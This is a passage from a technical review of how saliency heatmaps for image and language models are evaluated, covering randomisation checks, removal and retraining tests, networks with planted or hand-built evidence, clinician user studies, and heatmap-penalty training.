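Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation results with those of a removal test on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, in which they replaced the patches with the highest attribution scores with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, which do poorly on the randomisation test, clearly outperformed the input gradient and integrated gradients. Several of the researchers had helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, so they had a stake in the outcome. Blurring also destroys outlines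 and texture, so a method that traces outlines could do well without being sensitive to the class. But the argument about noise does not depend on this comparison. Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation test only to detect whether scrambling the network has an effect.

### Revised versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the score. Their smooth version averages each heatmap over 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before comparing heatmaps, and scrambles the network from the bottom up. With less noise in the heatmaps, the gradient methods did worse, but the differences between methods narrowed only a little. The largest gap in SSIM on VGG-16 shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34.

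Their efficient version drops the comparison between pairs of heatmaps. It sorts the values of a heatmap into bins and computes the entropy $\xi$, which is high when the values are spread evenly over the bins. The score is the relative rise in entropy after scrambling the whole network:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $e$ is the original heatmap and $\hat e$ the one from the scrambled network. This version ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient methods, which reverses the original order. It also usually put random heatmaps near the bottom, although Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad sometimes ranked even lower.

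Hedström and colleagues then checked whether the tests' scores stay stable under small disturbances and change under large ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the three versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74. One of the revised versions came first in all 16 comparisons, often by a small margin.

The entropy score ignores where the values are, a weakness that matters for masks. If scrambling moved all the heat from a boat to the water but kept the same values, the score would be 0, as if nothing had changed.

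All ten attribution methods in this study changed at least somewhat when the network was scrambled, so Hedström and colleagues count them all as passing, including guided backpropagation. Even a pass or fail verdict therefore depends on how much change someone requires.

### What a pass shows

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its heatmaps changed a lot after scrambling, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test cannot support that conclusion, because a method that highlights what the model uses least can also pass. If a faithful method passes and all its heatmaps are then reversed, so that the hottest pixels become the coldest, the rank correlation between the original and scrambled heatmaps does not change, and the reversed method passes too.

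Grad-CAM is a less artificial example. It passed the tests of Adebayo and colleagues, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that it highlights animals in a part of the picture that the network cannot use. Sensitivity to the model is necessary for faithfulness, since a heatmap that does not depend on the model cannot describe it. But it is not sufficient, because the heatmap can depend on the model in the wrong way.

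### Deletion and insertion

Removal tests check whether the hot pixels matter to the output. A deletion curve starts with the whole picture, removes the hottest pixels first, and plots the output against the share of pixels removed. If the heatmap is right, the output should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. An insertion curve starts with a blank or blurred picture and restores the hottest pixels first, so a large area is good.

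Suppose a picture has four patches, and a model's output for "boat" is the sum of their contributions. The hull adds 0.6, the water 0.3, the sail 0.1, and the sky 0. Heatmap A ranks the patches hull, water, sail, sky. Heatmap B ranks them hull, sail, sky, water.

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap A | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Heatmap B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.38 |

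Each area is the area under the straight lines that join the points. The insertion areas are 0.75 for A and 0.63 for B, so A is better on both tests. B would score better against a mask of the boat, because its two hottest patches are the hull and the sail. The removal test correctly ranks A higher, because this model uses the water more than the sail.

In this model the contributions add up, so each heatmap's deletion and insertion areas sum to 1. They need not when cues interact. In the earlier example of an object and a watermark, suppose the two cues fill two of the four patches and a heatmap ranks them first. If the score is the maximum of the two cues, the deletion area is 0.38 and the insertion area is 0.88. If the score is the minimum, they are 0.13 and 0.63. The heatmap ranks the cues equally well for both models, but it scores worse on deletion and better on insertion for the maximum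 model. *CAMAL* compares removal scores between models, and this is another reason not to do so.

### Pictures unlike anything in training

A classifier sees nothing like a photograph full of grey holes in training, so its output may fall because the picture is unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed, and most of the original fall came from the pictures being unfamiliar.

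Their remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), is to compute a heatmap for every training and test picture, replace the hottest pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures. If accuracy drops more than it does after removing random pixels, the hottest pixels were informative. They tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on three collections of photographs, removing up to 90% of the pixels and training five networks for each condition.

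Hooker and colleagues used an artificial dataset to show why retraining helps. Only four of its 16 features carried information about the label. They removed features according to the worst possible ranking, which put the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until only the four informative features remained.

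On the photographs, the input gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than random rankings. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single heatmap. Two variants of SmoothGrad did much better than random. One averages the squares of the noisy heatmaps, and the other uses their variance.

The main objection to ROAR is that the new network is not the one the heatmaps explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret. Suppose every horse picture has a copyright tag, and a network relies only on the tag. A faithful heatmap highlights the tag, so ROAR removes it. The new network learns to recognise the horse instead, accuracy hardly falls, and the heatmap gets a poor score even though it correctly identified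 the shortcut. Hooker and colleagues propose removing more and more features to expose such redundancy, but this only shows that the data contain two cues, not which one the original network used.

Retraining also lets the new network use the positions of the missing pixels as an additional cue, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), an earlier paper by Srinivas and Fleuret, notes. If a heatmap covers a boat exactly, removing the pixels it highlights leaves a boat-shaped hole, and the new network can predict the label from that shape. Removing everything inside a segmentation mask has the same problem.

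### Repairs to ROAR

In 2022, Rong, Leemann and colleagues proposed ROAD, which fills each removed pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours. This makes the shape of the removed region harder to recognise, and the test does not require retraining the model.

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) divides every picture into the same fixed patches, which avoids irregular holes. It removes one patch at a time and computes the rank correlation between the heat in each patch and the fall in the class score. The method aims to keep the damaged pictures within the range of the model's training data, and it allows comparisons between models. The paper also proves that removing regions along the outlines of image-dependent segmentation masks can leak information. But removing patches one at a time misses redundant cues, as in the watermark example.

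*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that both ROAR and ROAD also have a persistent bias towards blurry heatmaps. Consistent with this, the method proposed in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) did slightly worse than Grad-CAM in a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, but about equally well after its heatmaps were smoothed.

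This is probably because neighbouring pixels hold similar information. Removing pixels according to a sharp heatmap leaves scattered gaps, which a network can fill in from the surrounding pixels, while using a blurry heatmap removes whole areas. Blurry heatmaps also tend to overlap better with object masks, as the comparison of Grad-CAM with HiResCAM suggested. A method may therefore do well on both ROAR and IoU because its heatmaps are blurry, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems.

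### How far removal scores agree

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested the removal scores themselves. They used one network trained on CIFAR-10, four attribution methods and an edge detector. For the main score, they changed up to 100 pixels in each picture, one after another, and averaged the fall in the output:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

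Here $f(x^{(k)})$ is the output after changing $k$ pixels, $L$ is the total number of pixels changed, and the angle brackets denote the average over all images. A high score is better if pixels are changed in order from highest to lowest attribution, and a low score is better if the order is reversed.

The ranking of attribution methods depended on small choices in the test. When Tomsett and colleagues replaced the pixels with the highest attribution first, the gradient multiplied by the input did best if they used the average colour, but SHAP did best if they used random colours. When they replaced the pixels with the lowest attribution first, the ranking reversed. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation, did best, and the gradient multiplied by the input came last.

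The edge detector did well because it gives low values to large areas of uniform colour. Replacing those areas with the average colour removes little that a classifier needs. A method that does not use the model can therefore get the best score on a removal test.

The ranking also varied from picture to picture. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means the same ranking on every picture and 0 means rankings that agree no more than chance. Researchers often treat rankings with an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which had made the rankings look more stable by consistently ranking low. Even a very precise average over 10,000 pictures can therefore be a poor guide to which heatmap is best for the next picture.

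Tomsett and colleagues also computed a simpler score, the correlation between a pixel's heat and the effect of changing that pixel alone. It was close to zero on average for every method, and within each method its correlation with the main score was between 0.00 and 0.34. They present these figures, which come from one small network, as an illustration. They recommend using several scores and investigating where the scores disagree.

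### A benchmark for segmentation models

Removal tests remain standard in 2026, and some now treat different parts of the picture separately. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, study models that label every pixel. They use a mask to divide the picture, but the score comes from the change in the model's output. Let $s$ be the average probability that the model gives the target class inside the mask. They replace the hottest 20% of the pixels inside the mask with an average value and compute the relative fall in $s$:

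$$\text{target deletion drop} = \frac{s_{\text{before}} - s_{\text{after}}}{s_{\text{before}}}$$

They then do the same with the hottest 20% of the pixels outside the mask, and call the size of this effect leakage. For a good method, the effect should be large inside the mask and small outside it.

The paper compares four attribution methods on three segmentation models, using images from PASCAL VOC and SBD, a related dataset. One method covers squares of the image and measures the fall in $s$. It had the largest effect inside the mask and the least leakage, partly because it measures almost the same thing as the test. The paper's own method, which combines those measurements with gradients, beat the better of the two gradient methods on deletion inside the mask in all 11 runs on SBD and all 6 on PASCAL VOC.

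Insertion gave a different order:

| Insertion gain | SBD | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled gradients, as in Grad-CAM | 0.281 | 0.123 |
| Gradients cell by cell, as in HiResCAM | 0.226 | 0.060 |
| Covering squares | 0.097 | 0.031 |
| Combined method | 0.114 | 0.074 |

The method that scores best on deletion scores worst on insertion. Sakib and colleagues explain that insertion favours broad heatmaps and advise against ranking methods by insertion alone.

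The leakage score has the same flaw as IoU for grading attribution methods, because it penalises a faithful heatmap when the model relies on context. It is more useful for judging the model, because a large effect outside the mask shows that the model depends on something there.

The sign of the effect matters too. For the HiResCAM-like method on one PASCAL VOC model, the average leakage was about 2.565, against 0.265 and 0.116 for the other two. A probability cannot fall by more than 100%, so a figure above 1 means that removing the pixels raised the model's confidence in some pictures, at least once to more than three times its original value. Either those pixels had been evidence against the target or the damage to the picture disrupted the model's prediction, whereas the word "leakage" suggests that the model depended on helpful context.

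### Removal tests for vision-language and language models

In a vision-language model, attribution methods score input tokens, which are words, parts of words or patches of the image. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the model's original response fixed, remove tokens in order of their scores, and measure the probability the model still assigns to that response. They test image patches alone and then patches and words together.

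VTRACE follows the influence of each token through the model's written reasoning. In one example, a question depended on an officer's cap. Scores based only on direct influence ranked the cap 164th among 176 image patches. Adding up all the indirect paths moved it to 2nd. On six benchmarks with Qwen3-VL-8B, VTRACE beat the best of seven other methods by an average of 6.8% on insertion and 9.3% on deletion for image patches. For patches and words together, the gains were 7.1% and 18.0%.

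The results for image patches are the relevant ones for comparison with a mask, but holding the response fixed affects them. If the response has already mentioned a cap, the model can predict many of the later words from that sentence without the image. Likelihood may therefore stay high after the removal of a patch that was essential when the model first wrote about the cap. Letting the model write a new response to the damaged image is a better test for someone who cares about the final answer.

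Some removal tests for language models keep each word at random, with a probability equal to its score. This avoids a hard cut-off, but Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that it compares methods on different amounts of text. If one method gives every word a score of 0.8 and another gives every word 0.1, the test keeps eight times as many words for the first. On film reviews, the expected number of words kept ranged from 8 for one method to 80 for random scores. In the test of whether the kept words preserve the output, random scores beat every method except Huang and Chan's own, which kept 62 words.

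Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $s_i$ is the score of word $i$ and $m$ is the number of words. Every method then keeps the same expected share of the text, and they repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95. After the correction, random scores came last on average at finding words that are enough to preserve the output. At finding words whose removal changes it, they still beat at least two of the eight methods on each of the two language models tested. Most methods had an advantage over random scores only when $\pi$ was above about one half. Huang and Chan cannot tell whether the models need more context or the methods rank the top words wrongly.

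### What to run before giving mask feedback

The first test should be a randomisation test of the overlap between heatmaps and masks. The evaluator scrambles all the network's weights, computes new heatmaps for the same pictures, and measures their overlap with the same masks. This requires no training. If mean IoU is 0.62 with the trained network and 0.58 with the scrambled one, nearly all of the overlap comes from the pictures and the attribution method.

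If the overlap changes, the next step is to remove the hot area inside the mask and the hot area outside it separately. Each removal needs a control, such as a hole of the same size and shape in a cold part of the picture, because any hole can disturb a classifier. Repeating the test with a second kind of filling is also useful, since Tomsett and colleagues found that the filling can change the result.

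| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Overlap stays about the same after scrambling | No verdict on the model from this overlap; try another attribution method or pictures with several objects |
| Overlap changes after scrambling | Going on to removal, but no verdict yet |
| Removing the hot area outside the mask lowers the score much more than the control | The model relies on that area in this picture; correct it if the area is a shortcut |
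| Removing that area has no more effect than the control | No alarm yet; the heatmap may be wrong, or another cue may be enough, so remove both or show the area alone |
| Removing the hot area inside the mask lowers the score much more than the control | The model relies on something inside the mask, which could still be a shortcut such as a chest tube |

ROAR is a poor choice here because it evaluates heatmaps by training new networks, while the feedback concerns an existing one. A stricter test of the attribution method requires a model whose evidence is known because someone planted it.

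These results apply to the network as it was when tested. A heatmap penalty changes the weights at every training step, and can teach the network to produce better-looking heatmaps without changing what it relies on. Anyone who trains with a penalty therefore needs to repeat the removal test on the finished network, using the same image areas as before, even if the new heatmaps no longer highlight them.

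## Heatmaps tested on models whose evidence is known

If an experimenter decides what a model relies on, the heatmap can be compared with a mask of that evidence instead of a mask of the object. Heat in the wrong place then counts against the attribution method, since the model's evidence is known. The experimenter can set a network's weights by hand, so that its evidence follows from its design, or train a network on doctored data, for example with a watermark on every picture of one class. Training gives a more realistic network, but the experimenter then has to confirm that the network uses the watermark.

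Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on two pictures. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge, and the other had a circle in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The network labelled both pictures correctly, even when shown only the edge shapes, but did no better than guessing when shown only the central ones. It had apparently learned to ignore the centre, so a faithful heatmap would score lower against a mask that included all the shapes.

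### Networks built by hand

The main network in *AttributionLab* names the most common colour in a picture. Each picture has four patches of different colours on a nearly black background, whose red, green and blue values are all 20. The network detects the four colours, counts the pixels of each and passes the counts through softmax. Its detectors consist of ReLUs. For whole numbers, the expression

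$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(I_{>4}(x) - I_{>5}(x))$ is 1 only if $x$ is 5. A colour detector combines three such units, one each for the red, green and blue values, and responds only if all three match.

The evidence is therefore known for every pixel. Pixels of the winning colour raise its probability, pixels of the other three colours lower it, and background pixels do nothing. Write $g_j$ for this true contribution, which is 1, −1 or 0, and $a_j$ for the heatmap value, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Zhang and colleagues compute

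$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|}$$

Precision is the share of the heat that lies on real evidence. It is calculated like in-mask share, except that the mask marks the evidence and negative heat counts too. Recall measures how much of the evidence the heat covers. If all the heat is on one relevant pixel, precision is 1 and recall is close to 0. The F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$ for precision $P$ and recall $R$, is high only if both are high. A method fails the test if its F1 is below 0.5.

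| Method | Result on the colour network |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values | Passes if the sign of the heat is ignored; low precision and recall, and a fail, on positive or negative evidence alone |
| Integrated gradients | Fails with a black baseline; much higher precision, and a pass, with the true background colour |
| Occlusion | Fails with the wrong replacement colour; much higher precision, and a pass, with the true background colour |
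| LIME | F1 above 0.6 with segments from SAM, between 0.5 and 0.6 with those from an older program, Quickshift, and below 0.5 with those from another, Felzenszwalb |
| Grad-CAM | Passes on positive evidence; high recall, but blur lowers precision |
| Information bottleneck attribution (IBA), which masks feature maps | Passes on positive evidence; high precision, with recall similar to Grad-CAM's |
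| Extremal perturbation, which searches for a region that preserves the output | Passes on positive evidence; high recall, low precision |

Zhang and colleagues smoothed the true evidence to allow for the coarse heatmaps of Grad-CAM, IBA and extremal perturbation. Grad-CAM still came last when they ranked eight methods by F1 on positive evidence.

The result is weaker evidence against integrated gradients than it appears. Zhang and colleagues had added units that respond unpredictably to any unfamiliar colour, to imitate how trained networks behave on unfamiliar pictures. Black is one of those colours, although it is hard to tell apart from the background colour by eye. The background pixels therefore do change the output compared with a black picture, so the heat on them is correct for that comparison, but it is not the comparison anyone intended. In a trained network, nobody knows which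 baseline would avoid this problem.

LIME's success with SAM also depends on the pictures, where each coloured patch is both an object that SAM can segment and evidence that the network uses. If a classifier used only a dog's ear, a segment covering the whole dog would spread the heat over the rest of the animal and make the heatmap less faithful.

A second hand-built network counts white pixels on black and outputs the remainder when the count is divided by 30. Integrated gradients, DeepSHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation were almost perfect on it. IBA, which had come second on positive evidence in the colour network, ranked below every other method except the random and constant heatmaps included as dummies. Because a method that passes on one network can fail on the next, Zhang and colleagues treat their test as able to show only that a method is not reliable for every network of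 this general type. They also acknowledge that their networks don't fully resemble trained ones.

Zhang and colleagues also used hand-built networks to check removal tests. They compared the F1 ranking of the eight methods with their rankings on insertion and deletion, using black for the missing pixels. They report rank correlations of 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion in the network that responds unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, and 0.42 and 0.61 in a version that doesn't. These figures don't match the rankings printed with them, which give −0.36 and −0.19 for the first network and 0.76 and 0.67 for the second. Either set of figures supports their conclusion that unfamiliar pictures make removal tests less reliable. The results for the two networks aren't fully comparable, though, because the F1 ranking uses only positive evidence for the first and all the evidence for the second.

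### Leaving a trained network only one useful cue

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, forced a network to use planted evidence. They collected 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species and paired species that are easily confused, such as the common tern and Forster's tern. In the main experiment, they replaced each species label with the result of a coin toss and altered every picture whose new label was positive. The birds no longer predicted the labels, so a network that ignored the alteration would average only about 50% accuracy on new pictures, and one that reached 95% had to be using the alteration.

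They tried five alterations: blur around the edge of the picture, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of noise, and a watermark with the letters "IMG" and four digits. The mask covered everywhere the alteration could appear, even in pictures without it, because a network can base its decision on the absence of a watermark, and heat on the empty corner would then be correct. Zhou and colleagues point out that an earlier benchmark with planted features, Yang and Kim's *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), overlooked this possibility.

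Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, nearly all the heat should fall inside the mask, whatever its size. None of the five attribution methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% of its heat inside masks that covered 40% of the picture, compared with 40% for a uniform heatmap. The methods often did better on pictures with a watermark than on those without. LIME can cover up a watermark to measure the effect, but it cannot easily create one where there is none.

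Zhou and colleagues also computed heatmaps during training. As accuracy rises, the network must rely more on the alteration, so the share of heat inside the mask should rise too. It rose clearly only for SHAP with watermarks, while the other combinations showed weak or noisy trends. In another experiment, they varied how visible the alterations were. Again, only SHAP showed a consistent trend, and only for watermarks. It found the more visible watermarks more easily, whereas an inspector needs the most help with artefacts that are hard to see.

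Another experiment let the birds carry some information by keeping each original label with a probability $r$ between 0.5 and 1. If Shapley values divide the accuracy of a perfect classifier between the bird and the alteration, the alteration should get at least $1.5 - r$, or 70% when $r = 0.8$. Only the watermark results came close to this, even for SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. I give this experiment less weight than the others because the rule divides accuracy over a whole dataset, while a heatmap divides the output for one picture, and the two can differ.

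Zhang and colleagues object that experiments like this do not guarantee that a network uses the planted features as intended. For example, a network might use the letters "IMG" and ignore the digits. This mainly affects recall. The network still cannot reach 95% accuracy without information from inside the mask, so a large share of heat outside it remains suspicious. A smaller problem is that accuracy depends on labels, while heatmaps explain scores. The bird could change the score slightly without changing the label, so the correct share of heat inside the mask might be somewhat below 100%.

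The same design works for text. Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The networks reached over 97% accuracy, which they could only do by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received an average of 10.3% of the attention weight over eleven training runs, so attention in these networks was barely better than chance at showing which words mattered.

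Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test their chosen attribution method before using it to inspect a real model. They would first train a model that has to use a known feature, then check that the method highlights that feature.

### When the background is enough on its own

Doctored data is harder to interpret when the original object still predicts the label. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) cut birds and dogs out of photographs and put all the birds against a sky and all the dogs in a bamboo forest. To confirm that their network had learned to use the backgrounds, they showed it the backgrounds alone, and it labelled 97% of them correctly.

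This shows that the background was sufficient, but not that the network ignored the animals. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data that was highly accurate with the animal alone, the background alone, or both. The animal and background are redundant cues, like the object and the watermark in the earlier example, so a heatmap with some heat on the dog may be right.

Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal heatmap that was hot across the background and blank on the animal. They used SSIM, the similarity measure from the randomisation tests. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while two variants of SmoothGrad scored 0.06 and 0.08. One reason may be that a heatmap concentrated on a few pixels is a poor match for an evenly hot background, even if those pixels are all in the background.

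In a second comparison, Adebayo and colleagues weighted the ideal heatmap by each method's own heatmap for the background without the animal. Scores rose to between 0.78 and 0.98, and the variant that had scored 0.08 now came first. They take these results as evidence that the methods identify the shortcut. But the second comparison largely tests whether a method highlights the same parts of the background with and without the animal, which an unfaithful method could also do. The first comparison gives their conclusion more modest support.

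### Shortcuts the inspector does not know about

The researchers in these experiments knew where to look, but someone inspecting a model usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied that situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each case they added a shortcut to the training pictures of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

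They tested reliance directly, without heatmaps, by adding the shortcut to pictures that a model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as faulty if more than 85% of these pictures switched to the shortcut's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every shortcut and every class.

They then compared the heatmaps with an ideal heatmap that highlighted only the shortcut. The table gives the average SSIM for pictures with a hospital tag.

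| Pictures and model | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, faulty model | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, normal model | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees, faulty model | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees, normal model | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, faulty model | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, normal model | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

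The faulty models' scores are less encouraging when compared with the normal models' scores. On the dog pictures, the input gradient matched the ideal heatmap slightly better when the model did not use the tag. Guided backpropagation had the highest score for every model, faulty or normal. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods are prone to false alarms. Someone who saw a tag highlighted in a heatmap could easily reject a model that does not rely on it.

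SSIM may exaggerate both detection and false alarms. A tag is small, so the ideal heatmap is blank almost everywhere, and any mostly blank heatmap will resemble it whether or not it highlights the tag. The share of heat on the tag would have been a more direct measure. Even with this flaw, the comparison gives little reason to think that the methods distinguish a model that uses the tag from one that doesn't.

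The methods did worse on blurred backgrounds. Although the models relied on the blur, similarity to the ideal heatmap was between 0.13 and 0.35 across all methods and datasets. A table in the paper's appendix has much higher figures for blur on hand X-rays, from 0.49 to 0.92, but the paper's conclusion that the methods struggle with blur agrees with the lower figures.

Adebayo and colleagues computed heatmaps for clean pictures to imitate an inspector who has never seen the shortcut. They compared the faulty model's heatmaps with the normal model's, because similar heatmaps would give the inspector no warning. For models trained with the tag, similarity was between 0.64 and 0.75 for guided backpropagation and between 0.32 and 0.42 for the other methods. They conclude that none of the methods reliably reveals an unknown shortcut. By their own rule of thumb, though, a score of 0.2 to 0.4 means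 weak similarity, so most of the heatmaps did differ. But an inspector normally has only one model and so cannot make this comparison. Even with a second model, the inspector would need to know how much the heatmaps of two normal models differ.

A mask doesn't help much here either. If the test pictures contain no tag, the heatmap has nothing outside the hand to highlight, even if the model would respond strongly to a tag. Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps can help confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects. The inspector has to use pictures that contain the shortcut and compute the heatmap for the class the shortcut predicts. It is then just as easy to add the tag to other pictures and see whether the labels change.

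### What people do with the heatmaps

A heatmap can fail to expose a shortcut either because it doesn't show the shortcut, as with the blurred backgrounds, or because it does and the reader draws the wrong conclusion. Better attribution methods would help only with the first problem.

In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 participants to act as quality testers at a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw pictures, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. For a normal model, the median rating was 4 with input gradients, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For a model that relied on backgrounds, the median was 2 with input gradients and SmoothGrad, but still 3 with integrated gradients. Some participants still recommended the faulty model.

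Most participants noticed that the faulty model's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, but many of them still did not firmly reject the model. They were much more decisive about a model trained on wrong labels, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mostly because its predictions were wrong. Wrong predictions won't reveal a model's shortcut as long as the shortcut holds.

The 2022 study had 200 participants and added a control group that saw only predictions. Adebayo and colleagues told some participants about possible shortcuts but not others. The control group's median rating for the faulty model was 4, whether or not they had been told. With SmoothGrad heatmaps it was 3 in both cases, which is less favourable but not a rejection. The only group to reject the model, with a median of 2, had been told about possible shortcuts and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class score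 responds to a concept the user chooses, such as a hospital tag. TCAV can test directly for a suspected tag, but the user has to think of testing for it.

Most of these participants were not making decisions in their own field, but Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They judged two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. A randomly chosen 226 of the clinicians also received heatmaps, and the other 231 did not.

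Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, heatmaps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the study found no reliable benefit. The results are compatible with heatmaps undoing more than half of the biased model's harm or adding to it. According to The Hospitalist, all the clinicians saw the two cases without AI first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the changes from baseline. This would not bias the comparison between clinicians with and without heatmaps, because heatmaps were assigned at random.

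The heatmaps for at least one of the biased models showed the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted features of age, such as low bone density, and in one example the highlighted area was clearly outside the lungs. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway. Jabbour says in the article that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

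Other studies also find little benefit for diagnosis. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. A model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding SmoothGrad heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant. This experiment does not show whether the heatmaps would have helped the surgeons notice a faulty model.

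Many evaluations ask clinicians only for their opinions. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, most of 26 medical experts preferred Grad-CAM to LIME, but they were neutral on whether either increased their trust in the AI. For *PulmoX-Net*, a classifier of chest X-rays, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM heatmaps and rated their plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average. In 9% of the heatmaps, they saw signs that the model was attending to artefacts. All 100 heatmaps came from correct predictions, the cases in which a model that relies on a shortcut also appears most reliable.

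Software that compared the biased pneumonia model's heatmaps with a mask of the lungs would have flagged the heat on the bones, without relying on a busy clinician to notice it. But it would still miss any shortcut that the heatmaps don't show.

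## Training a model to keep its heatmap inside a mask

Software that measures heat outside a mask can also train a model to produce less of it, by means of a heatmap penalty. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) introduced the best-known penalty in *Right for the Right Reasons*. They train a network to minimise

$$\underbrace{-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log P_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} + \underbrace{\lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(B_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log P_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} + \underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2}_{\text{small weights}}$$

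where $n$ runs over the pictures, $k$ over the classes and $d$ over the input numbers of a picture.

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Since $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, this term is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta_i$ small, a standard way to discourage it from memorising the training pictures.

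The middle term is the heatmap penalty. It takes the input gradient of the log-probabilities, summed over the classes, then squares and adds up the values where $B_{nd}$ is 1, which marks inputs that a person has judged irrelevant. If nobody has annotated a picture, $B_{nd}$ is 0 everywhere and the picture adds nothing to the penalty, so people need to annotate only some of the pictures.

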